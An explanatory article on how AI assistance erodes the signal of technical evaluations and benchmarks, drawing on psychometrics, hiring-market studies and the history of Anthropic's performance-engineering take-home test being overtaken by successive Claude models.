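# Designing technical evaluations that resist AI assistance

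## What a technical evaluation measures and how AI tools enter it

A technical evaluation is a scored task used to judge a technical ability, such as programming, mathematics or research. Employers use these tests to choose engineers, universities use them to grade coursework, and AI developers use them to compare models, so the *test taker* may be a person or an AI model. In either case, software can now do much of the work. AI models can search the web and write and run programs, so a high score may reflect those tools more than the ability being tested. Test designers have responded by looking for tasks and rules that keep scores informative.

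### Scores as evidence

Evaluators can't observe programming ability directly. They see a program and assume that the person who wrote it has a lasting quality that will also show in other work. Psychologists call such an assumed quality a construct, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A plainer name is the *intended ability*, meaning whatever the evaluation is supposed to measure.

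When a test score is used to infer something that can't be observed directly, other unobserved things might explain the same score. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores go up with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The psychologist can't tell which from the correlation alone and has to collect other facts. Anxiety would be more likely if high scorers also struck their friends as tense, and ambition less likely if scores were unrelated to career aims. A high score on a programming test is now ambiguous in the same way, because it may reflect the ability of the candidate or of the candidate's AI model.

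A test's *signal* is how much an evaluator can learn from its scores about differences in the ability it is meant to measure. The signal is high if strong programmers reliably outscore weak ones, and low if scores mostly reflect something else, such as who pays for the better AI model, even if the numbers look precise.

The same reasoning applies to a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat benchmarks as measuring instruments like psychological tests and write the inference as

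$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $I$ for the conclusion someone wants to draw, and $A$ for the assumptions needed to draw $I$ from $M(F)$. More ambitious conclusions require more assumptions. Even concluding that a model would do about as well on new questions of the same kind requires enough questions, a fair sample of them, and a model that did not learn from the test itself. That conclusion can still be partly wrong. When researchers collected a new set of pictures to match ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures than on the old, but their ranking stayed the same. The old scores were decent evidence for ranking the models but poor evidence of how often any of them would be right.

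When a test taker has tools, the most important assumption in $A$ is that getting the score required the ability. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score supports a claim about a capability only when the test's *protocol* keeps that capability necessary for success. The protocol is everything that fixes how the test is run: the task, the permitted tools, the information within reach, the feedback and the scoring. Two tests with identical questions can therefore measure different things if only one allows internet access.

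A *shortcut* is a way to get a high score that does not require the ability the test is meant to measure. It is not necessarily cheating. Shao and colleagues point out that an ordinary web search may be within the rules of a test and still ruin the measurement.

Often, nobody had very carefully checked the inference from benchmark score to ability even before AI tools weakened it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, reports that few, if any, have gone through the kind of validation that Cronbach and Meehl had in mind. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing, such as reasoning, should rank models more alike than benchmarks that claim to measure different things, but in the study they did not. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a score format or task structure agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject.

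### A candidate with a take-home, a model with a benchmark

A *take-home* is a hiring test that a candidate does alone, on their own computer, within a time limit. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes one that the AI company Anthropic introduced in early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make programs run faster. Candidates received a slow program for a simulated chip and had four hours, later reduced to two, to speed it up. In the original version, they first had to find and fix a bug. The simulator counted the clock cycles the program took, and fewer was better. The instructions allowed AI tools, since candidates would have them on the job.

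A candidate could therefore give the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and submit whatever it produced. The score a person gets that way is the *delegation score*. While it is low, a candidate who wants the job has to contribute something. Once it is higher than most people can score on their own, delegating is the sensible strategy, and the result mainly measures how good Claude is. Successive Claude models raised the delegation score so much that Hume had to redesign the test more than once.

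Even when candidates don't delegate everything to AI, their results depend on their tools. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an idea of the size of this effect. METR gave people eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an already trained AI model), a task similar to Anthropic's take-home. It randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the random assignment makes the models a more likely explanation for the gap than differences between the people. An employer who saw only the finished scripts could easily mistake the gap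 for a difference in talent.

In the second setting, an AI model takes the test with no person involved. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. A summary page, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives two results for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 56.8% by reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search, the ability to open pages, and a code interpreter (a program that runs code and returns the result). Over the full set of questions, the difference is nearly 200 more correct answers.

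The first figure better reflects what the model has learned and can work out unaided. The second is more useful to someone who plans to use the model with a browser, provided that the extra answers came from research rather than from a web page that discusses the exam. *Search-time contamination* occurs when an agent finds a test's own questions or answers online while taking the test. To guard against it, the testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model read the records of every attempt, and marked an answer wrong if they confirmed that it came from such a source.

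In both hiring and model evaluation, a tool can do the work that was meant to reveal the test taker's ability. An employer is hiring the person and can get the AI model separately, so the employer needs to separate the human's contribution from the tool's. When the test taker is a model, there may be nothing to separate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with the software that connects it to its tools. On that view, a search engine the agent uses is part of the test taker.

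Scoring what a candidate and an AI model produce together predicts differences between employees only if the score varies with the candidate. Many employers hesitate to ban AI from their tests because new hires may work with it on the job, which is a fair reason. Cronbach and Meehl observed that an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, so long as the block test predicts something useful. But when every candidate's best move is to submit the same model's answer, the test may forecast quite accurately what each new hire could produce on day one and still give the employer no reason to prefer one of them.

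Evaluators can also control and observe a model more closely than a human candidate. They can remove a model's tools and run it again on the same questions, which produced the two figures for Humanity's Last Exam. A human candidate remembers the task, so a second attempt without AI would not measure the same thing. Evaluators can also record every search a model makes and every line of code it writes, while an employer usually receives only a finished file and hasn't seen the candidate work.

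### How an agent uses tools

An *agent* is an AI model that works in many steps and can call tools such as web search or a code interpreter. The model itself only takes in text (and often images) and produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, makes it an agent. The harness gives the model the task and a list of available tools. When the model's output contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then produces another request or a final answer. This loop may repeat a few times or many thousands.

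A model can search for an answer with little prior knowledge of it. The model writes a query, and the harness sends it to a search engine and returns a list of titles and short extracts. The model picks a page and the harness fetches its text. If the text lacks the answer, the model writes a better query, perhaps using a name or technical term from the first page.

Code works the same way, except that the agent can check a program by running it. Suppose a mathematics question asks how many ways dominoes can cover a 4-by-20 board. The person who set it may have wanted to see whether the test taker can find a rule that builds the count for a long board from the counts for shorter ones. An agent might first write a program that lists the coverings one at a time. There are about 617 million, so the program exceeds its time limit and the harness returns an error. The model reads the error and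 writes a second program, which works along the board column by column and keeps only running totals. It tests this program on a 4-by-2 board, whose five coverings are easy to count by hand, then runs it on the full board and submits the result. The second program uses some mathematical insight, though a standard programming technique would supply it. A grader who sees only the final number cannot tell how much reasoning the agent did.

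If the task also returns a score, as the simulated chip does with its cycle count, the agent can keep trying changes to the program, measuring each one and keeping those that lower the count. People work this way too, but they are slower and get tired.

An AI agent's results vary from run to run, so evaluators usually give it several attempts, and its score depends heavily on how they count them. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task. Over three attempts, its chance of succeeding every time is about 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once is above 98%. The second figure is the relevant one for a job candidate who can run an AI model several times and submit the best result.

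By late 2026, agents can work this way through very long tasks. METR measures them by their time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an agent succeeds with a given reliability, such as half the time. After METR updated its measurements in November 2026, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

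AI models do less well on tasks that can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Most technical tests, however, are short and have answers that a machine can check, which makes it harder to design them to resist AI assistance.

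### Resistance, difficulty and realism

The *resistance* of a test is the degree to which it keeps its signal when test takers can use AI models, search and code. Making a test harder does not necessarily increase its resistance. An easy test ends in *saturation*, where nearly all the test takers of interest score near the top and the scores no longer separate them. This happened to MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87%, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note. A test that nobody can do also fails to separate people. When planning a replacement for the take-home, Hume worried that a task hard enough to stop Claude might also be impossible for a human in two hours.

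A test's *realism* is also at stake, meaning how closely its tasks and working conditions match those it is meant to predict. Hume chose the take-home format largely for this reason. Candidates worked on a problem that resembled the job, in their own editor, with nobody watching and with time to understand an unfamiliar system. These conditions also give an AI model everything it needs to solve the problem.

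Anyone who sets a technical test now has to work out how the test stops measuring test takers' ability when they have AI tools, which designs still measure it, and what those designs sacrifice, above all in realism.

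## How a test loses its power to tell test takers apart

Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, can quantify a test's signal. For a single question, they can use its *information*, which is how precisely an answer measures the test taker's ability. For a whole test given to a group, they can use the correlation between scores and ability, which is 1 if scores rise exactly linearly with ability and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Both measures depend on who takes the test. A quiz on long division may rank ten-year-olds well but be useless for ranking engineers.

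### What a single question is worth

Item response theory, a standard model of how people answer test questions, gives the chance $P$ that a test taker gets a question right as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test taker's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance of success is one half. The discrimination, $a$, sets how quickly that chance rises as ability passes the difficulty. The question's information is

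$$I = a^2P(1-P)$$

With $a = 1$, a question that a test taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units of information about their ability, while one they have a 99% chance of answering correctly provides about 0.01. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so reducing it to 0.5 takes 16 of the harder questions or about 400 of the easier ones.

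Making an easy question more discriminating doesn't make it more informative. If $a$ doubles for the 99% question while ability and difficulty stay the same, the success rate rises to 99.99% and the information drops to about 0.0004. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found the same pattern for AI models when it applied the formula to HellaSwag, a benchmark of sentence completions. Questions were most informative when their difficulty was close to the model's ability, and far from that point, higher discrimination made little difference.

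When candidates can use an AI model that sometimes answers the question alone, the curve itself changes. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, assume that a candidate who can do the human part of a task passes it. Anyone else pastes the task into the AI model and passes with probability $c$, the model's own success rate. If $F$ is the chance that a candidate can do the human part, then

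$$P = F + (1-F)c = c + (1-c)F$$

Every candidate now has at least the AI model's chance of passing, $c$. For a candidate whose chance of passing is $P$, the question keeps a share $1 - c/P$ of its information. That share is $(1-c)/(1+c)$ when the candidate's ability matches the question's difficulty. If the AI model passes half the time, a third of the information about such a candidate remains, and the evaluator needs three questions to learn as much as one would have provided without AI. If it passes 90% of the time, the evaluator needs 19. The loss is greater for weaker candidates, because those with no skill and those with a little both pass mainly on the AI model's answers.

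Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of AI use, but their algebra is easy to check. Its weak point is the assumption that candidates either copy the AI's answer or don't use it at all, since real candidates also edit the AI's answer or mix it with their own. An evaluator can estimate $c$ by giving the question to the AI model repeatedly before any candidate sees it, but a few runs give only a rough estimate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% after five failures in five attempts, and ruling out a rate above 10% takes 29 failures in a row.

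### Saturation

Under the formula, a test saturates when the ability of the test takers of interest is so far above the difficulty of nearly every question that little information is left. Even a long benchmark may depend on few of its questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that on three AI safety benchmarks, a small minority of questions provided most of the information about a model of median ability, while the vast majority provided little. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that many benchmark questions provided almost no information, especially about the weakest and strongest models. Part of this loss of information came from treating each question's estimated difficulty as exact, and allowing for uncertainty in the difficulty largely avoided it.

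Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested 60 benchmarks for saturation. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score yet reached. They call it stagnation instead if the top models bunch together at a low score, because better models may separate again later. To grade saturation, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error to get $R$, then computed $e^{-R^2}$. The result is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

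That count depends on a debatable choice. To keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues computed standard errors as though each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For a benchmark of 2,500 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, their index is 0.69, just short of the 0.7 that counts as high. If the standard error used all 2,500 questions, the index would be practically zero. When they tried the full number, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category. So the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

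Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Submitting the better of two answers

Many technical tests give a graded score, such as a cycle count, instead of a pass or fail. A simple model shows what delegation does to them. Suppose that the score $h$ each candidate would get alone is an exact measure of the skill the employer cares about, and that these scores follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every candidate can also hand the task to the same AI model and receive the delegation score $A$. They submit whichever is better:

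$$S = \max(h, A)$$

The submitted score $S$ rises with skill $h$ only when $h$ is above $A$. If $h$ is normally distributed, the covariance between $S$ and $h$ equals the share of candidates above $A$. Dividing that share by the standard deviation of $S$ gives the correlation. When $A$ is at the human median, half the candidates are above it, $S$ has a standard deviation of 0.58, and the correlation is about 0.86. The correlation falls to 0.52 when the AI model reaches the 90th percentile of candidates and to 0.22 at the 99th.

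| Delegation score | Candidates tied at that score | Pairs of candidates the test can still order | Correlation with skill | Correlation with some scoring noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Human median | 50% | 75% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 90th percentile | 90% | 19% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 99th percentile | 99% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.05 |

An employer who hires only the best may not notice the decline for a long time, because candidates above $A$ keep their exact order however many others are tied below them. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the employer wants the top 50. If the AI model is at the 90th percentile, 900 applicants are tied, but the best 50 are all among the other 100, and the employer can still identify them perfectly from their scores. If the model is at the 99th percentile, only ten applicants score above it, and the employer has to choose the other 40 at random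 from the remaining 990. Much the same happened with Anthropic's take-home. Hume could still identify the strongest candidates after more than half of applicants would have done better by delegating to a model, and lost that ability only when a later model matched the best candidates.

Even those last ten are hard to identify reliably. On average they beat the AI model by about a third of a standard deviation, and real scores include some luck, because AI models give different answers on different runs and people get stuck on bugs. The last column of the table adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every score. Without AI, this noise hardly matters. With AI, 990 people would otherwise tie, and luck will raise about 45 of them further above the shared score than skill raises a typical member of the top ten.

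### Who gains from the help

In this model, the AI's answer replaces the candidate's, but other kinds of help affect the ranking differently. If AI raised every score by the same amount, the order of candidates would not change, and no information would be lost if the scale had no maximum. A test with a fixed set of questions still loses information when everyone gets equal help, because all the questions become easier. If everyone's ability rises by two units, a candidate who had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly now has an 88% chance, and the question provides less than half as much information.

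When the AI's answer replaces the candidate's, the weakest candidates gain the most and many people end up with the same score, which economists call pooling. Discussing the paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Bo Cowgill says the outcome depends on the covariance between ability and the gain from AI. Differences between people shrink if weaker people gain more, but AI can make skill easier to see if stronger people do.

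The gain may also depend on how well a candidate steers the AI model, in which case the test starts to measure that skill. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person worked alone first and then with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People averaged 55.5% alone, while GPT-4o alone scored 71% and Llama 39%. The study estimated each person's ability alone and with AI, using a relative of the item response formula, and found a correlation of only 0.34 between the two. The variance in ability was 59% smaller with AI than without, and being better at solving problems alone made about half as much difference when people worked with AI.

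So an employer who allows AI in a programming test may get a different ranking even if the scores are still well spread out. It is hard to tell from this study how different the ranking would be. Most participants answered only three questions alone, which is little evidence of anyone's ability, and among those who answered six the correlation was 0.64. Both AI models were also far weaker than current ones, and a person can add much more to a model that gets 71% of the questions right than to one that gets nearly all of them right.

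### What happened to job applications

Economists have studied this kind of loss in hiring, where the evidence is often a piece of writing. In a theory Michael Spence published in 1973, an employer can learn about applicants from something that has no value of its own, provided that it is harder for weaker applicants to produce. A cover letter tailored to a particular job is an example, but AI makes such letters easy for everyone to write.

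Vaccari (2026) works out the consequences mathematically in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that being taken for a strong applicant is worth 10, and that each unit of quality in a letter costs a weak applicant 5 and a strong one 2. A strong applicant can prove their ability with two units, at a cost of 4, because copying them would cost the weak applicant the full 10. If AI cuts the weak applicant's cost to 1.5 per unit, the strong applicant needs about 6.7 units to stand out. With AI, at 1 per unit, this costs the strong applicant 6.7 instead of the earlier 4. Writing by hand would cost over 13, more than the benefit of 10, so a strong applicant who doesn't use AI submits a letter similar to the weak applicant's, and the employer can't tell them apart. In Vaccari's model, the employer can distinguish them again with enough evidence that AI is less able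 to produce, such as a supervised work trial.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested the idea on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT. An AI model graded how closely each written proposal fitted its job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal graded one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By 2024, it helped as much as cutting the bid by about $15.

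Employers had good reason to care less about tailoring. Before ChatGPT, each extra point on the 18-point tailoring scale was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point increase in the share of hired workers who finished the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT, the association was close to zero. The later sample of completed jobs was much smaller, but it was large enough to rule out an increase of more than about half a percentage point.

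Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In their simulated market, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on their model of how workers bid and employers choose, and nobody has observed them directly.

The proposals' average tailoring went up, and so did its spread, from a standard deviation of about 3 points to 4.6. Simple pooling would instead predict that the proposals all become alike. Uneven use of AI could explain the wider spread. In the delegation model, if the AI model is at the 99th percentile but only half of the candidates use it, scores have a standard deviation of 1.36, which is larger than without AI, while their correlation with skill falls to 0.37. An evaluator who sees a wide spread of scores therefore can't conclude that the test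 still separates candidates by skill.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an AI cover-letter writer that the same platform launched in April 2023, only for workers on certain paid plans. Their sample has 5.8 million bids on web-programming and internet-marketing jobs. Comparing workers with and without access, they found that the tool made letters more tailored and helped previously weak writers most. After the launch, the link between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%, while the link between a worker's reputation on the platform and hearing back grew by 22%. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and the link with tailoring weakened even for letters written without it.

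Galdin and Silbert's ratings of completed jobs are more direct evidence of lost information than callbacks, which show only what employers believed and not whether they were right. Both studies use Freelancer.com, so they aren't independent confirmations. Evidence from elsewhere broadly agrees, with some complications. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found that on Upwork, another freelancing platform, clients' choices in the job categories most exposed to AI depended less on workers' profiles and more on price after ChatGPT's release. Clients may have trusted the profiles less, or human skill may have mattered less once AI could do more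 of the work.

A programming test shows ability more directly than a cover letter does, so the effects may differ in size in programming tests. The same mechanism applies as long as weaker candidates gain more from AI than stronger ones do.

### "It was a poor test anyway"

A test that an AI model can pass may still have been a good test of people before AI. The Freelancer.com proposals predicted which workers would do the job well until AI became common, even though workers typically spent less than two minutes reading the job post and writing one, and an AI model can produce a better one in seconds. This contradicts the common claim that any test an AI model can pass was never much good, which implies that people's scores had little to do with their later performance even before AI.

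Hume says that Anthropic's take-home predicted job performance. An early candidate who scored far above everyone else went on to find a workaround for a compiler bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees with little else on their résumés. These examples include only people Anthropic hired, so they don't show how the rejected candidates would have done, but they do suggest that the test had some value.

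The reply is stronger when the job has changed along with the test. In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026), a hiring manager at Anthropic, calls the traditional coding interview a "weak but useful predictor" of success on his teams. He stopped using it in October 2026. His reasons include that AI is now better than people at small coding challenges and that his most effective engineers succeed regardless of how well they do on them. If he's right, banning AI from the interview would restore an accurate measure of something his teams no longer need. His account is one manager's impression, without figures, and it doesn't show that the interview was useless when engineers wrote most of the code themselves.

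When the test taker is an AI model, the purpose of the test may be to find out whether the model can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid, top models all scoring near the maximum can mean that they have mastered the task. In that case, the benchmark has served its purpose, though researchers who want to rank those models need a harder one.

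## Anthropic's performance take-home and the models that beat it

Anthropic's take-home test for hiring performance engineers has gone through three versions because Claude models caught up with the first two. Hume, a lead on the company's performance optimisation team, designed all three and published their history in January 2026. Anthropic released the original test at the same time, so outsiders could try it and check some of the account.

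### The test and the simulated chip

In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and spending far more than before on accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for AI models. It had too few engineers who could make programs run fast on them. When Hume invited people on Twitter to get in touch, so many promising candidates replied that the company couldn't interview them all, so Hume spent two weeks designing a test to screen them.

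The problem had to resemble the job, be enjoyable and require no narrow expertise, since good engineers can learn the specifics later. Hume also wanted a wide spread of scores, so the task offered more separate improvements than even a strong candidate could finish. This also kept the result from depending on one insight. Anthropic's general guidance asks candidates to do take-homes without AI, but Hume made an exception. AI models were worse at completing long problems than short ones, so candidates could use them during the four hours and still need to show some skill of their own.

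The accelerator exists only as a Python simulation. An outsider's write-up, *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), describes the version that Anthropic released. In each clock cycle, the chip can do up to 12 operations on single numbers, six vector operations (which each apply the same operation to eight numbers at once), two reads from main memory, two writes and one control instruction. The program must schedule in advance which instructions run together in each cycle, whereas an ordinary processor, as trirpi explains in *anthropic performance takehome*, works this out in hardware. The program must also manage a scratchpad, a small fast memory that holds 1,536 numbers, and fetch each number from main memory before using it, while ordinary processors copy data into fast memory automatically.

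The task sends 256 numbers down a tree, each starting at the top. The tree has 11 levels, doubling from one node at the top to 1,024 at the bottom, and every node holds a random number. At each node, the program mixes the value with the node's number, scrambles the result with a fixed formula, and moves left if the result is even or right if it is odd. It does this 16 times for each value, returning to the top after the bottom level. Hume deliberately chose a task unrelated to deep learning, which most performance engineers had not worked on at the time.

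The slowest version of the starting code does one thing at a time and takes 147,734 cycles. The 256 journeys are independent, so a candidate can handle eight at a time with vector operations and pack the instructions into the parallel slots. In the original version of the test, candidates could also split the work over several processor cores, and Hume intended this step as a warm-up.

After that, memory becomes the bottleneck. Each value's next node depends on the result of the previous step, so each of the 4,096 steps needs its own read from main memory. At two reads per cycle, that takes at least 2,048 cycles. But the top four levels of the tree have only one, two, four and eight nodes, so a program can load their 15 numbers once, keep them in the scratchpad and pick the right one with selection instructions. Each value passes through those levels twice, so this halves the reads and lowers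 the memory limit to 1,024 cycles.

### A thousand candidates

About 1,000 people completed the take-home over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its current performance engineering team. Many candidates kept working past the four-hour limit because they were enjoying themselves. The best of these untimed submissions included small compilers that packed instructions automatically.

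Hume's evidence that the scores predicted job performance is the handful of successful hires already described, such as the engineer who worked around a compiler bug. Anthropic has published no figures relating scores to later performance. It was also hiring performance engineers through its standard interviews at the time and could have compared the two groups, but Hume reports no such comparison. People who did well on the take-home presumably had to pass interviews too, which may partly explain why those hired did well in the job.

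Even job performance figures for the people hired might not have shown how well the test predicted performance. Suppose that scores had a correlation of 0.5 with job performance among all 1,000 applicants, which would be very good for a hiring test, and that Anthropic hired the 50 top scorers. Their scores would vary much less than those of the whole group, so the expected correlation among them would be only about 0.2. With so few people, that is hard to distinguish from zero. To get a clearer result, Anthropic would have had to hire some low scorers for comparison, which few employers would want to do.

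### Opus 4 and the second version

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which produced a faster program than almost any human had managed in four hours.

Claude had also solved an earlier interview question of Hume's. In 2023, early Claude models could answer Anthropic's live interview questions, which used common tasks that the models knew well. Hume wrote a new question that required more problem-solving and less knowledge, based on an obscure problem from work. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic still uses the question because its other live questions don't resist AI either.

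The take-home was easy to fix because the problem had far more work in it than anyone could finish in four hours. Hume used Opus 4 to find where the model began to struggle, and started the new version there. According to the notes released with the code (Anthropic, 2026), the second version's starter program took 18,532 cycles, so it already included about an eightfold speed-up. Hume also tidied the code, added some features to the simulated chip, and removed the multiple cores, which Claude had mastered.

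The second version lasted several months. It depended more on clever ideas and less on debugging and writing a lot of code, which made it more like the tests Hume had first wanted to avoid, where success depended on a single insight. Hume also cut the time limit from four hours to two because candidates struggled to find a free half-day, which was delaying hiring by weeks. The shorter limit probably made the test less resistant to AI. People typically spent about an hour reading and understanding the problem, which left them one hour to improve the program, while Claude read it much faster.

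### Opus 4.5 and the cycle counts

Hume watched a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 work on the second version in Claude Code. In under an hour, it cleared the first bottlenecks, made the usual small optimisations and reached Anthropic's pass mark. Then it stopped because it had concluded, as most people do, that memory bandwidth ruled out further progress. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a trick for getting round the limit and went on improving the program. After two hours, it had matched the best two-hour score by any human, set by someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

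Because of the hint, this session overstates how well a candidate would have done by simply delegating. But the model had passed before Hume gave it the hint. When Hume's team also ran it in an internal harness that lets a model use extra computation on a problem, it beat the best human within two hours.

Anthropic's published counts are all for the version that starts at 18,532 cycles:

| Model and conditions | Clock cycles |
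|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in the internal harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual Claude Code session (about equal to the best human in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than two hours in the harness | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

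Hume doesn't say what the trick was, but judging by the cycle counts, it was probably the one with the top of the tree. Opus 4's 2,164 is just above the 2,048 cycles that the program needs if it reads every node from main memory. Other attempts stalled at about the same count. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, running in a loop that keeps the best programs and asks for variations on them, reached 2,160 cycles in about half an hour for $3. Two more hours barely improved on that. So for a while, the strongest candidates had found one idea that the models hadn't, until Opus 4.5 found it after being told only that a better score existed.

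The delegation score also depends a lot on the software around the model. With the same two hours, Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 cycles in a casual session and 1,579 in the harness. An employer who measures it with one quick session will underestimate what a candidate with better tools can submit.

Anthropic had already used the result to advertise the model in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025), which says the model scored higher than any human candidate ever had within the two-hour limit. A footnote adds that this took several parallel attempts and a method for selecting among them, and that without a time limit the model "matched the best-ever human candidate" in Claude Code. Two months later, Hume wrote that the fastest human solution was still substantially better than anything Claude had achieved. Both statements can be true if the footnote refers to people who took the timed test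 and Hume included those who kept working afterwards, but Anthropic hasn't explained the difference.

### Two options that Hume rejected

Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, which is plausible when candidates work at home unsupervised, although Anthropic relies on such a rule for its other take-homes. Hume also believed that because people still played a vital part in the team's work, there should be some way for them to distinguish themselves while using AI, as they would on the job.

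Hume says that performance engineers at Anthropic now spend their time on difficult debugging, system design, analysing performance, working out how to verify that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. He says these skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context, so an engineer could be indispensable over a month at work but unable to show it in two hours.

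Other colleagues wanted to keep the test but require candidates to do substantially better than Claude Code alone. Hume objected that Claude works too fast. He argued that a candidate who spent the first hour understanding the problem would always be behind, finding out afterwards what Claude had done, and that the best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

The best human score in two hours is some evidence against this, since one person steering Claude 4 did as well as the much stronger Opus 4.5 did alone. Later evidence favours Hume. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* gave the released task to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March 2026, with instructions adapted from another project. The model reached 1,523 cycles in about two hours and eventually 1,347. The human input after that setup was about five short sentences, mostly variations on "keep going".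 If candidates had to beat 1,347 cycles in two hours to earn any credit, they would need to improve on the best human score Anthropic has recorded for that time limit by about 15%, and the employer would have almost nobody left to compare.

### A replacement that failed and one that worked

Claude could now write most of the code for a new test, so trying a replacement took little effort. The first attempt adapted one of Hume's trickier optimisations at Anthropic, which transposed a table of data (turning its rows into columns) on a chip whose memory is divided into banks. When several requests go to the same bank at once, they have to wait for each other, so the difficulty is arranging the data to avoid this. Claude had the simulated version ready in under a day.

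Opus 4.5 then found a solution that Hume hadn't thought of. It left the data as they were and rewrote the whole calculation to run the other way round. This wouldn't have worked in the original case at Anthropic, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. Claude made some progress on the new version but missed the most efficient solution, and the test looked ready. Hume still had a doubt and ran the model again with a larger thinking budget, and it solved the problem.

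Hume thinks Claude had seen plenty of relevant material in training, because engineers on many kinds of chip have struggled with transposition and bank conflicts. Hume had worked the answer out from first principles and so may have overestimated how original it was. The episode also shows the risk of checking a test against a model only at ordinary settings. If Hume had stopped one run earlier, Anthropic would have introduced a new test that its own model could already solve.

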